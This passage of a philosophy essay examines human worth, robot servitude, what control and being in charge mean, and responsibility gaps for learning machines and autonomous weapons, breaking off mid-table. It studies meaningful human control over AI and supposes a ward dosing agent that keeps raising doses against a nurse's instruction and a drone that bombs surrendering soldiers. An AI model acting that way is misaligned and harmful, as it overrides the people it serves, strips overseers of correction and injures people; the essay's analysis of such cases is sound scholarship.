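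None of these theories makes tool use the test of human worth, and it would be a bad test. Newborns use no tools, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. A theory that based worth on tool use would exclude both groups but include the chimpanzees Goodall saw using tools.

Of the accounts of human worth, the one based on rational nature comes closest to involving tools, because Kant's capacity to set ends includes taking means to them. It also has the most difficulty explaining the worth of newborns, who can't yet weigh one end against another. Kantians can reply that newborns have the capacity in an undeveloped form, but this doesn't cover people whose disability permanently prevents them from developing it. Some therefore say that worth belongs to every member of a kind whose typical members are rational. Critics ask why an individual should have worth because of what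 others of the same kind can do, and this version of the theory is close to basing worth on species.

If moral status depends on sentience, the capacity to feel, then newborns, disabled adults and oxen all have it. Peter Singer, the best-known defender of such a view, holds that similar pains matter equally whoever feels them. But he also thinks the wrongness of killing depends partly on whether a being is aware of itself as existing over time. On his view, a newborn has moral status, but her life does not have the same protection as an adult's, which many people find hard to accept.

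If human worth rests on membership of the human species, every human being has it, whatever they can do. Defenders of this view have to explain why biology should matter so much, and their view would exclude a rational Martian.

Relationships can explain parts of moral standing that mental capacities do not. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that ties such as the one between parent and child matter to a person's moral standing. Writers on robots have taken up the same idea. *Social Robots and Society* attributes disagreement about whether robots deserve moral consideration to differing views about which properties robots can have or imitate and about how people relate to them. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker thinks that people can wrong robots. In the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, she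 points out that manufacturers make social robots soft, touchable and responsive so that people will bond with them, and concludes that people should take similar care in how they treat the robots.

The relational theory is also the only one of the four on which being a tool could directly lower someone's worth. If moral standing consists in how others relate to a being, and everyone in the household relates to the weaver as a tool, then he seems to have a tool's standing. That is a strong reason to reject the theory in its pure form. A defender can say that standing depends on how people ought to relate to him. But then something about the weaver must explain why they ought to, and the other theories are attempts to identify it. Llorca Albareda also rejects purely relational accounts and proposes combining relationships with properties.

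A machine that uses tools would therefore make little difference to any of these theories. If it could reason or feel in the relevant sense, it might acquire moral status of its own, but none of the theories implies that humans would lose any of theirs. The property that gives people worth doesn't have to be unique to them.

### Points inside a circle

Another difficulty with basing worth on rational capacities is that people have them to different degrees. If these capacities give people worth, people who reason better might seem to be worth more than others, and a machine that reasoned better than any human might seem to be worth more than everyone.

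John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), answered the worry about ranking with what he called a range property, which things can have equally even though it depends on something that varies. For example, a point (x, y) lies inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin if x² + y² < 1. The points (0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0) are at very different distances from the centre, but they are equally inside the circle. For Rawls, the relevant property of people is the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. Everyone who has this capacity to the required minimum has an equal claim to justice.

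The obvious objection is that people who have enough of the capacity still have it to different degrees. If the capacity is what matters, why should those differences stop mattering once someone has enough? Calling the capacity a range property describes equal worth without yet giving a reason for it.

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Ian Carter argues that respecting people as agents involves refusing to look inside them and grade their capacities, once they have the minimum that agency requires. He calls this "opacity respect", because it treats the person as opaque. For example, a doctor may ask whether a patient understands what a painkiller does and can decide about it. If the patient can, her refusal counts as much as a cleverer patient's, and it would be insulting to give it less weight. Carter's reason for ignoring differences in capacity is moral, so he doesn't have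 to deny that they exist.

Even on this account, the doctor has to look inside far enough to check that the patient meets the minimum, and newborns and some people with severe cognitive disabilities don't. Rawls counted infants because their capacity will normally develop, but he admitted that people who permanently lack it were a difficulty, and he left it unsolved. Opacity respect therefore can't be the whole basis of human worth. Part of the basis must be what these people can feel, or their place among other people.

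However, the circle shows why neither a blurred line nor a clever machine would reduce the worth of anyone within the range. If someone draws the circle with a thick pencil, it may be unclear whether a point under the pencil mark is inside, but (0.1, 0) is still inside. Finding a new point near the centre doesn't put any other point outside.

### The Vatican's tool and Bryson's servant

The people who most want a firm line between humans and machines have reasons that this argument doesn't address. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence by two Vatican departments, says that AI is "a tool, not a person". It holds that only humans are moral agents, who decide freely and accept the consequences. The departments worry that developers blur the line by describing AI in human terms. If people come to see human intelligence and AI as nearly equivalent, they may start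 to value each other for the work they can do. Children who grow up with chatbots may begin to see teachers as dispensers of information.

But the Vatican's note explicitly rejects the idea that a person's worth depends on skills or on cognitive and technological achievements. The Vatican bases that worth on God creating people in his image, and adds that dignity remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an older person who is suffering. If that is right, no machine could take a person's worth away. The Vatican wants a clear line between users and tools so that people don't forget their worth, which is the weaker reading of "insecure".

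Pope Leo XIV takes a similar position in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented in May 2026. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, says he writes that human beings always transcend their achievements, their data profiles and "any possible technical simulation". The word "possible" includes future machines, which makes this a stronger position than basing human worth on what machines can't yet do. *Antiqua et Nova* does make some claims of that riskier kind, such as that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, but its account of dignity doesn't depend on them. Readers who don't share the theology need another basis for human worth, but they can still accept that it doesn't depend on performance.

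The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends a firm line between users and tools without appealing to theology. Bryson (2010) titled her chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves*, by which she meant that robots should be "servants you own", as opposed to "people you own". In her view, servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, a robot can be a servant without being a person, and it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. Her main reason is that this mistake harms human beings. People may spend their limited time and attention for relationships on a machine, and institutions may blame a machine for decisions their own staff made.

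She had seen how easily people make this mistake. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. She was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it.

Another of her examples is less convincing. A train doesn't stop as scheduled at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. This is a loss of responsibility, but the passenger hasn't mistaken the ticket machine for a person. The railway company removed the staff, and it could do that while consistently describing its machines as tools.

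Bryson later stopped using the slogan in talks. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explains that she had assumed everyone agreed that humans can't be slaves, and had thought she was plainly saying that robots aren't human. She came to realise that the word "slave" always evokes the history of human slavery. In a 2016 addition to the post, she argues more carefully that people will own whatever they manufacture, and that owning a moral subject, meaning a being with moral claims on others, would be wrong, so people should not manufacture moral subjects. Bryson's *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* states the conclusion as a duty "not to build AI we are obliged to".

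This makes designers responsible for maintaining the line. It also implies that they could fail, and that a manufactured thing could then have moral claims. The weakest step is from manufacture to ownership. Bryson calls this ownership a political and economic reality, but ownership is created by law, and lawmakers could rule it out here, just as parents can't legally own the children they make. Her rule also doesn't cover how to treat a moral subject that somebody has built anyway, although her premise implies that nobody should own it.

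### Servants who want to serve

In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) asks whether people could ethically use artificial creatures as intelligent as themselves for unpaid labour. The few philosophers who had written about this mostly thought it would be a new form of slavery. Petersen thinks it could be permissible, even if designers make the robots want to serve. In a later chapter, "Designing People to Serve", he makes this claim harder to defend by granting that the servants could be persons with full ethical standing like our own. Following a tradition that goes back to Locke, he distinguishes the biological category "human" from the category "person", which would include the film character ET.

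He argues, roughly, that slaves have to give up the lives they want in order to serve someone else, while a robot whose greatest pleasure is doing laundry gives up nothing by doing it. The robot's makers chose its desires, but he says human beings don't choose the desires they start with either. He adds that the robot can't complain that its makers should have given it a different character, since a robot with a different character would have been a different robot.

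A common objection is that the same reasoning would permit genetic engineers to produce eager human servants. Petersen replies that few ethical views can easily explain why even that would be wrong. This is a fair challenge, but people who are more certain that breeding human servants is wrong than they are of any ethical theory will conclude that the theories have missed something.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious space probe whose makers have designed it to want to dive into the Sun for the sake of science. It goes to its destruction joyfully. In their view, the joy doesn't excuse the makers, who have created a being with moral standing like a human's and made it value its life far too little. They propose that anyone who creates such a being should give it a proper sense of its own worth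 and the freedom to explore other values, including ones its makers don't share.

Petersen's defender could point out that parents will run into a burning house for a child, and nobody thinks they lack self-respect. But parents can also value their own lives, and usually do. The probe's makers decided how little its life would matter to it, and they get the data. This reply is weaker against the laundry robot case if the robot understands its own worth, could leave and prefers to stay. The robot would then resemble a nurse who loves her job, except that it isn't paid, which its makers would have to justify separately.

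The two sides disagree about whether making such a servant would wrong it, but they agree that something could serve as a tool and also have the full moral worth of a person. The first premise of the argument from price and dignity rules that out. Even if no such robot exists, the possibility is enough to show that calling something a tool doesn't settle how people may treat it.

### What a clear line can protect

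The weaker claim that survives is that people may be more likely to respect each other's worth if they can easily tell what can be wronged from what can't. Both the Vatican and Bryson can accept this without holding that worth itself depends on the line. Unlike the original argument, this claim is about psychology and institutions, so evidence could show it to be wrong. The evidence they offer for it is weak, since the Vatican's worry about children and chatbots is a prediction and Bryson relies mostly on anecdotes.

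There is better evidence that people can draw a clear line and put other people on the wrong side of it. Slaveholders knew the difference between a man and a plough, and still used men as tools. Bryson herself notes that cruelty is at its worst when people can dehumanise those in their power. So it matters which line people keep clear. The line between users and tools is a poor guide, because an ox is a tool that can suffer and a sedated patient is a person who isn't using anything.

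The weaker claim is a reason not to give the agent on the hospital ward a nurse's name and a sympathetic voice, if patients' families would then mistake it for someone who cares about them. It is at least as strong a reason not to list the night nurse as one of the agent's components in a staffing plan.

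## What control is, and what being in charge adds to it

A staffing plan could also name the night nurse as in charge of the ward agent. Whether she really is depends partly on whether she controls it, and control requires more than having an effect. If she trips over a cable and the agent goes offline, she has caused thirty pumps to stop adjusting, but she hasn't controlled them.

### From causing to controlling

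In the cable case, the nurse didn't control whether the pumps stopped. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) says that a person controls whether her arm goes up if it wouldn't go up without her intention to raise it, and if the same intention would also raise it in similar circumstances. The nurse had no intention of stopping the pumps, so her intentions made no difference to whether they stopped.

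The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more demanding definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), which Gentry quotes in full in *Extended Control Systems* (2020). A controls B if and only if A can put B into "whichever of B's normal range of states" A wants. If A wants B in a state that B could be in, but can't get it there, then to that extent A does not control B.

The definition says "normal range" because a nurse can control a pump without being able to make it do things it wasn't designed to do. The word "whichever" matters more. Suppose the hand-set pump jams at two millilitres an hour, and two is what the nurse wants. She gets the rate she wants all night, but she has no control of it, because she would also have got two if she had wanted three.

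The definition also mentions what A wants, which raises the question of whether a thermostat can control anything. Gentry reads "wants" as having a goal, so that a camera's autofocus can control the lens. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a reason to hesitate. Saying that an animal wants food is useful because the animal gets food in many ways, in response to different things it senses, and no single chemical explanation covers just those ways. A simple thermostat has one switch, and once we have described the switch, saying that the thermostat wants something adds little. We can still say, as engineers do, that the thermostat controls the temperature, if we mean only that it keeps the room at a set temperature despite the weather.

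Control usually needs information as well as power. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causing something differs from controlling it. A gunner who aims well has some control over where a shell will land, but none once it is in the air. Dennett says a pilot on the ground can keep controlling a drone because feedback loops show her what each push of the joystick has done. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands* says simply that one system controls another if it receives statements from that system and sends it commands.

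This also distinguishes control from prediction. An astronomer can predict the next eclipse but can't move the moon. A tenant with a thermostat can keep her room at whatever temperature she likes, even though she can't predict when the heating will come on tonight.

### The driver who does nothing

Someone can be in control without constantly acting, although feedback loops might suggest otherwise. In Carter's retelling of a well-known example from Harry Frankfurt, a driver named Al is coasting downhill under gravity alone. He is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he may never touch the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt still counts the coasting as something Al does, because Al is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and can do so more or less effectively. By contrast, when Al's pupils widen in the dark, the movement serves a purpose but isn't an action, because he doesn't guide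 it.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, builds on this example. He proposes that philosophers give up defining actions by the mental states that cause them, and start from the intuition that control identifies agency. (John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's "guidance control" is a more demanding idea, which adds a response to reasons.)

A driver whose brakes have failed without his knowing is prepared to intervene but not in a position to. Another driver has working brakes but isn't prepared to use them, because he is reading his messages. If the road is straight and empty, both cars will roll down the hill exactly as Al's does. A smooth descent is therefore poor evidence that anyone was controlling the car, and a quiet night on the ward is poor evidence that the nurse was controlling the agent. To find out whether someone was in control, we have to ask what would have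 happened if something had gone wrong.

### How often it would work

Asking what would have happened also helps distinguish control from luck. *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) describes Frankie, a poor batter who has never hit a home run. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit one, swings wildly and succeeds. His intention caused the home run, but he had almost no control over it, because he could hardly ever do it again, and certainly not if the ball came in an inch higher.

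Shepherd concludes that control is a success rate. To measure someone's control in carrying out an intention, imagine a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which she tries to carry it out, decide how close counts as success, and calculate:

degree of control = number of successful attempts ÷ number of attempts

For example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, so his control at that standard is 0.11. He gets within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control at those looser standards is 0.46 and 0.82. Shepherd thinks nothing precise corresponds to Bill's "total" control at darts, and that there is only a rate for each standard and each set of circumstances.

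The choice of circumstances therefore makes a large difference. Shepherd calls control "narrow" if everything outside the person stays the same, and "wide" if it varies. An amateur darts player may be good in his own pub with his own darts but much worse elsewhere, while a professional is good almost anywhere. Shepherd also separates "cold" circumstances from "hot" ones, in which fear or desire interferes. A basketball player who makes 91% of his free throws may keep missing when the game depends on it. Similarly, a measure of the ward agent's control could count only nights with full staffing and familiar patients, or also include nights when two patients stop breathing at once. A hospital could report a high figure just by leaving those emergencies out.

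The success rate also has to be combined with Dennett's "whichever", because people can succeed every time without having control. The nurse with the jammed pump always gets two millilitres, and someone who wants the sun to rise always gets a sunrise, but neither controls the outcome. Shepherd can exclude the sunrise, because he counts only successes that the person's intention helped to cause. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases directly by requiring that the goals not be a "foregone conclusion". It is safest to measure the success rate for each state that a person might reasonably want, including states she doesn't want today.

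### Riders, passengers and ministers

People often infer that someone has control from something else that usually accompanies it.

A rider pulling hard on the reins of a bolting horse is operating it, but she doesn't control it. On a calmer day she controls where the horse goes without deciding where it puts each hoof. Her friend, who owns the horse and is watching from the fence, has no control on either day, but a thief who rode well would control it.

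A taxi passenger neither owns nor drives the car, but she can get to any address in the city, and change her mind halfway, if the driver cooperates. She has much less control over which lane the driver uses or how hard he brakes. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so it may be pointless to ask whether the passenger controls "the taxi" without saying which aspect of the journey is meant.

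In many ports, a ship's captain takes a local pilot on board. The pilot knows the sandbanks and gives the steering orders, but the captain stays in command and may overrule her. He has authority over the steering even when he isn't using it. How much control he has depends on whether he would notice a bad order in time, and he might not in a harbour he has never seen.

A government minister has the authority to set a department's policy and answers to parliament for what the department does. But if thousands of officials carry out the policy, the minister may have little control over how any one of them treats a claimant. An official who quietly fails to carry out a reform, by contrast, has some control over it but no authority to block it. A thermostat is an extreme case. It controls the temperature better than most people could, but it has no authority over the house, and nobody holds it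 accountable if the pipes freeze.

### The control paradox

The taxi passenger gives up driving to get where she wants to go. People do much the same with machines. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) observes that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear losing control to it. Di Nucci finds the same pattern in politics, where citizens delegate power to representatives and then feel powerless.

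The paradox is not a contradiction, because what people gain control of differs from what they give up. Gentry describes a driver, Caroline, on a long empty road with a limit of 65 miles an hour and a regular police patrol. She turns on the cruise control so that she doesn't have to keep checking her speed. She no longer controls the throttle from moment to moment, but she keeps to the limit more reliably than she would with her foot. (Engineers speak of supervisory control when a person instructs a computer that does the moment-to-moment controlling itself.)

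A higher success rate isn't enough to keep the delegator in charge after a trade like this. Suppose the nurse keeps 90 out of 100 patients comfortable and safe when she sets the pumps by hand, and 98 when she uses the agent. Then one patient asks for less painkiller, because her son is visiting and she would rather be in some pain than drowsy, and the doctor agrees. If the nurse can enter this request and the agent complies, delegation has given her more control than she had before. But suppose the agent keeps raising the dose, because its makers built it to minimise pain. The nurse now almost always gets the result the makers intended, but she can almost never give the patient the lower dose she wants, which would have been easy with the old pump. The hospital has then given up control over what the pumps are for, even though its figures have improved.

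So the delegator must still be able to get a different outcome by changing her mind. She must also be able to find out that the delegation is failing in time to do something about it. Caroline passes both tests, since she can press the brake and see the speedometer. Neither test requires her to understand the throttle or keep a foot on it.

Chin and colleagues take the emphasis on outcomes further. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they hold that people can keep it without directly controlling AI systems. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook, to show that power over things isn't what matters most. This usefully corrects an obsession with off switches, but reliable success can depend on someone else's goodwill. A courtier who gets whatever he asks for because the king likes him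 reliably achieves his goals while the king is in a good mood. If one counts the days when the king is angry, the courtier's success rate is much lower, and it depends on someone he can't influence. People who get good results from a machine they couldn't correct are in a similar position, because they have no guarantee that the results will stay good.

### Five parts of being in charge

A person could pass the tests for delegation and still not be in charge, because being in charge also involves authority and a duty to answer for what happens. Accounts of human control over AI often combine these with control itself. In Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, meaningful human control is more than the right to operate a system. It also requires that people understand the system's decisions, can intervene in them, and can trace responsibility for them. Liu and Xu add that people must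 define the system's goals and keep final authority over crucial choices. One can sort these requirements into five components:

1. setting the technology's ends
2. understanding it well enough
3. having the power to change what it does or stop it
4. having recognised authority over it
5. being answerable for it

We can test whether a component is necessary by removing it, keeping the others, and asking whether the person is still in charge.

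One component of being in charge is setting ends. If the makers of the ward agent fix its targets permanently, and the nurse can only interrupt it, she is more like a guard than someone in charge. But a captain may be in charge of a ship even though its owners choose the destination, because he still decides the route, the speed, and whether to wait for better weather. People can be in charge at one level while others set the ends above them, as long as they have real choices at their own level.

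The power to intervene is close to useless without understanding. A hospital manager who has a stop button but can't tell a dangerous dose from a safe one could press it at the right moment only by luck, like Frankie with his eyes shut. He needs to know what the agent is likely to do, what trouble looks like, and what will happen if he steps in, but he doesn't need to know how the software works inside. He may also get some of this knowledge from an adviser, as a captain does from a pilot, but then he has to know when to trust the adviser.

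The power to change or stop the technology is also necessary. The nurse may understand that the patient in bed twelve is getting too much and have every right to lower the dose, but if the screen doesn't respond to her, she can only watch. Liu and Xu similarly require that a doctor who rejects the conclusion of diagnostic software be able to revise the result, and that the revision take effect. A stop button alone is a weak form of this power, because the nurse can only leave the pumps running or stop them. If every patient on the ward needs pain relief, stopping all thirty pumps may be worse than leaving a mistake in place. Chin and colleagues borrow the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal, and a nurse with only a stop button for thirty patients has very little of it.

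Authority is harder to test, because people use "in charge" in two ways. Suppose a hijacker who knows how to fly takes the controls of a plane and chooses its destination. Passengers may well say he is in charge. Air traffic controllers would say that he has seized the plane and that the captain is still entitled to decide where it goes. Being in charge in this second sense requires authority, and this is the sense that matters for a hospital. A hacker who got into the ward agent and set every dose flawlessly would not be in charge of the patients' treatment, because the patients never agreed to it and no hospital appointed him. But law and custom can recognise authority that isn't legitimate, as they once recognised a slaveholder's authority over the people he held.

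An absolute monarch is the obvious counterexample to the claim that being in charge requires answerability. He sets the ends, has the power and is recognized by everyone as ruler, but he answers to nobody, and it would be odd to deny that he is in charge. The best reply distinguishes having a duty to answer from having someone who can enforce it. A monarch who starves a province owes its people an explanation even if nobody dares to ask for one. Anyone who thinks he owes them nothing will have to treat answerability as a requirement for being in charge properly, rather than for being in charge at all. On either view, a hospital should want the people in charge to answer to someone who can enforce that duty.

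The first three components belong to control, and being in charge adds authority and answerability. On the ward at three in the morning, all five are present, but they are split between the managers, the software firm and the nurse. This split doesn't by itself rule out being in charge, since Chin and colleagues allow a group to be in control. A ship's captain and pilot manage well enough together, but they are on the same bridge and can consult each other immediately. The hospital is in charge of the agent overnight only if the nurse can reach someone who understands it, and someone who is allowed to change its instructions, before the dose does harm.

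### Whether control is good in itself

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, questions the common assumption that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. He points out that some control seems valuable for its own sake, not only for what it gets people. People admire self-control as a virtue, and they admire a gymnast's control over her body without asking what it is useful for. Control over another person is different, and its extreme form is slavery.

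Nyholm applies this to machines in two ways. If people act through an AI system, so that its goals are really theirs, controlling it may be a kind of self-control, and so partly good in itself. A hospital that failed to control its dosing software would then be failing to govern its own conduct. That seems right, though the harm to patients would surely be the main complaint. But if a robot looks and behaves like a human being, wanting complete control over it may be objectionable. Nyholm worries that such control represents one person's complete control over another, not that it wrongs the robot, since he doubts that robots will become persons. Leaving a humanlike robot uncontrolled could be dangerous, however, so he would prefer that people not build one without a strong reason, such as therapy for autistic children.

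Nyholm's objection is weaker than it first appears. Puppeteers have complete control over figures with human faces, and hardly anyone thinks this expresses approval of slavery. What a humanlike robot represents depends on what people do with it, and the objection applies much better to a robot that its makers sell as a perfectly obedient wife than to one that carries laundry.

Control over real people isn't always wrong either. A head teacher can tell a teacher which class to take, and a parent can stop a child from running into the road. Chin and colleagues cite a reply to Nyholm in which Vacek argues that people should want considerable but limited control over AI. If a machine turned out to be a person, its employer might still direct its work, but the machine would have to be free to refuse some orders and to resign.

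## Why it might matter that a person is in charge

Suppose the hospital finds that nobody is in charge of the ward agent at three in the morning, but that the patients are at least as comfortable and safe as before. It isn't obvious that anything is wrong. One argument that something is wrong is that if the agent harms a patient, someone should be responsible, but perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible. Another is that some decisions are so serious that leaving them to a machine fails to respect the person they affect. Philosophers have developed both arguments mostly in discussing weapons that choose their own targets, where the stakes are highest.

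### Machines that learn on the job

The argument about responsibility goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, because she can learn from it what to expect. If the machine does something the manual doesn't allow for, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is to blame. A technician on Earth may lose a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, and society then bears the loss.

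Matthias next imagines that the vehicle learns. It photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can point out that she gave no such command, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops around an apartment and injures a child.

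His argument is roughly this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. Nobody can predict or control in detail what a machine will do if it keeps learning while it works.
3. So when such a machine does harm, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias supports the premise about prediction by describing how engineers build these machines. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, so a better programmer couldn't always have prevented them. A person can't always supervise it either, since it may have more information than she does or act too fast, like software running sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Matthias doubts that people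 will give up such machines, so he asks for changes in moral practice and law.

The premise about control is weaker, because it doesn't say what the person has to control. A dog's owner can't predict what his dog will do, but the neighbours will rightly blame him if he lets it loose among toddlers. Matthias admits in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. He also says statistics about how well most lifts perform don't help assign responsibility, since they don't guarantee that a given lift won't err. But someone who knows a machine's error rate knows what risk she is imposing, and people often blame each other for imposing risks.

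### Whom to try for a war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a stronger conclusion than Matthias. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft identified them correctly. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would require too many resources, or it may have bombed them to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the machine does it.

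Sparrow rules out blaming the programmers, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it accepts that risk. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the more it can make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

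The commanding officer seems a better candidate, but Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame her for a weapon's choices. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target, and he accepts the same verdict for weapons that are autonomous only in the sense of being somewhat unpredictable. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, however, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.

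That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish them, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. The robot would also have to be something we would owe compensation if we found that we had punished it for something it didn't do. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would still put someone who matters at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the objection that there is no appropriate subject of punishment.

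Sparrow adds a moral premise that Matthias doesn't use. A just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who made the decision to kill, and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

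The argument depends on there being something between a tool and a responsible agent. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes too many decisions for his commander to control but understands too little to deserve punishment. The comparison may weaken the argument, because most people would say that a commander who sends children into battle is very much to blame for what they do there, even if he couldn't have predicted it.

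Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. The argument certainly contains a tension. If the weapon makes decisions in the full sense, it is hard to see why it isn't responsible for them. If it doesn't, calling the decisions "its" is no reason to excuse the people who sent the weapon. Children fall somewhere in between, which shows that a middle case is possible, but not that machines are an example of it.

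### What the commander controls

Some critics reply to Sparrow that a commander controls whether an autonomous weapon puts people at risk, even if she doesn't control which targets it attacks. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack enemy tanks. She doesn't control whether it attacks a particular tank, since under slightly different conditions the same order would have led it to another. But she does control whether anyone in the region faces a risk from the drone, because it will attack nothing unless she gives the order. So even if responsibility requires control, she can be responsible for taking that risk.

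A person in charge may have to answer for an outcome that is the opposite of what she wanted. If a lifeboat captain takes her crew out in a storm to reach a sinking yacht and two of them drown, their families can ask her why she took the risk, even if she was right to go. Whether they should also blame her depends on what she knew about the storm and the boat, and on whether a careful captain would have stayed in port.

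The commander should expect the same questions after her drone bombs the surrendering soldiers. She is to blame for sending it where soldiers were likely to surrender if tests had shown that it often failed to recognise a surrender, but perhaps not if it had recognised every surrender in thousands of realistic tests. In both cases she can tell the relatives why she sent it, but not why it bombed those particular men, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know. But an artillery officer whose shell drifts in the wind can't give that kind of reason either, and Sparrow doesn't conclude that using artillery is wrong.

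People other than the commander could also be responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already has a way to distribute responsibility. The officer who chose the region, the one who approved the weapon and the minister who paid for it can each answer for a part. But sharing responsibility can dilute it, until nobody has a large enough part to feel responsible for the deaths.

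Believing in a responsibility gap can also be harmful. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. For example, a commander who believes that nobody can be responsible for what a drone does has an excuse not to read its test results.

If the reply about risk is right, responsibility requires someone who can decide whether, where and for how long to use the machine, and who has good information about how often it goes wrong. That person doesn't have to control each thing the machine does. The hospital's managers could meet these requirements while asleep, provided they had studied the agent properly before installing it.

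### Denying the gap and welcoming it

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. This view has some merit, since people adapted their ideas of responsibility to limited companies, which can't be imprisoned. But a flexible process can also assign responsibility unfairly. If the ward agent makes a mistake, the easiest person to blame is the nurse, who was nearest.

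Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, deny the gap for a different reason. They think a harm that an autonomous machine causes may be blameless, like a patient's death from a lightning strike, in which case no blame is missing. Otherwise, someone is indirectly to blame, such as the people who designed, made or regulated the machine, just as a hospital is to blame if it knowingly buys a dangerous pump that then harms a patient.

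They think the real problem is what they call a control gap. A machine should at least imitate the results of guidance control, which is control that responds to reasons. The dosing agent, for example, should lower the dose when a patient's breathing slows. If a machine's control over its effects falls short of this standard, its risks are unacceptable, whether or not anyone can be blamed for them. Under this approach, designers and regulators should build and approve only machines that are safe enough, and no one has to watch each action.

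This view has the advantage of putting preventing harm before finding someone to blame. It works less well when many people each contribute a little to the harm. Suppose the software firm tested the agent on slightly too few elderly patients, the hospital shortened the training by an afternoon, and the managers assigned one nurse where there should have been two. Each lapse is small and common, but together they kill the patient in bed twelve, and the blame each person deserves seems too small for what happened. Small faults do sometimes have terrible results, as they do on the roads, but it is still hard to tell the patient's family that all the blame is accounted for.

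Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that people should sometimes welcome them. He goes further than a group of writers Friedman describes in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, who accept the gaps but see no need for much concern. Danaher's argument is about tragic choices, where every option involves a serious moral loss. He writes that people cope by deceiving themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. Each way has drawbacks, and he thinks machines could reduce the drawbacks of passing the choice on.

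Two patients may need the last ventilator, and a doctor who has to choose between them may be haunted by it for years. If software chose by a rule, nobody would have to live with having made that choice. This seems to be a benefit, but somebody would still have to choose the rule, and a rule that favours the young over the old is as tragic as the single choice. Using a rule would spread the burden over a committee that meets openly and can hear objections, which may be the best part of the idea. The argument also doesn't excuse a hospital that has one ventilator because it didn't want to pay for two.

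### Four things that can go missing

So far "responsibility" has mostly meant blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can cause gaps in at least four kinds of responsibility, and that Matthias and Sparrow discuss only one of these, culpability. The table applies the four gaps to the hospital.

| Gap | What is at risk | How it could arise on the ward |
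|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Fair blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | The agent gives a harmful dose that no one person could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to each other | The doctor can't tell a patient why the agent changed her treatment |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to a public forum | A state hospital can't justify its dosing policy because a private firm designed it |
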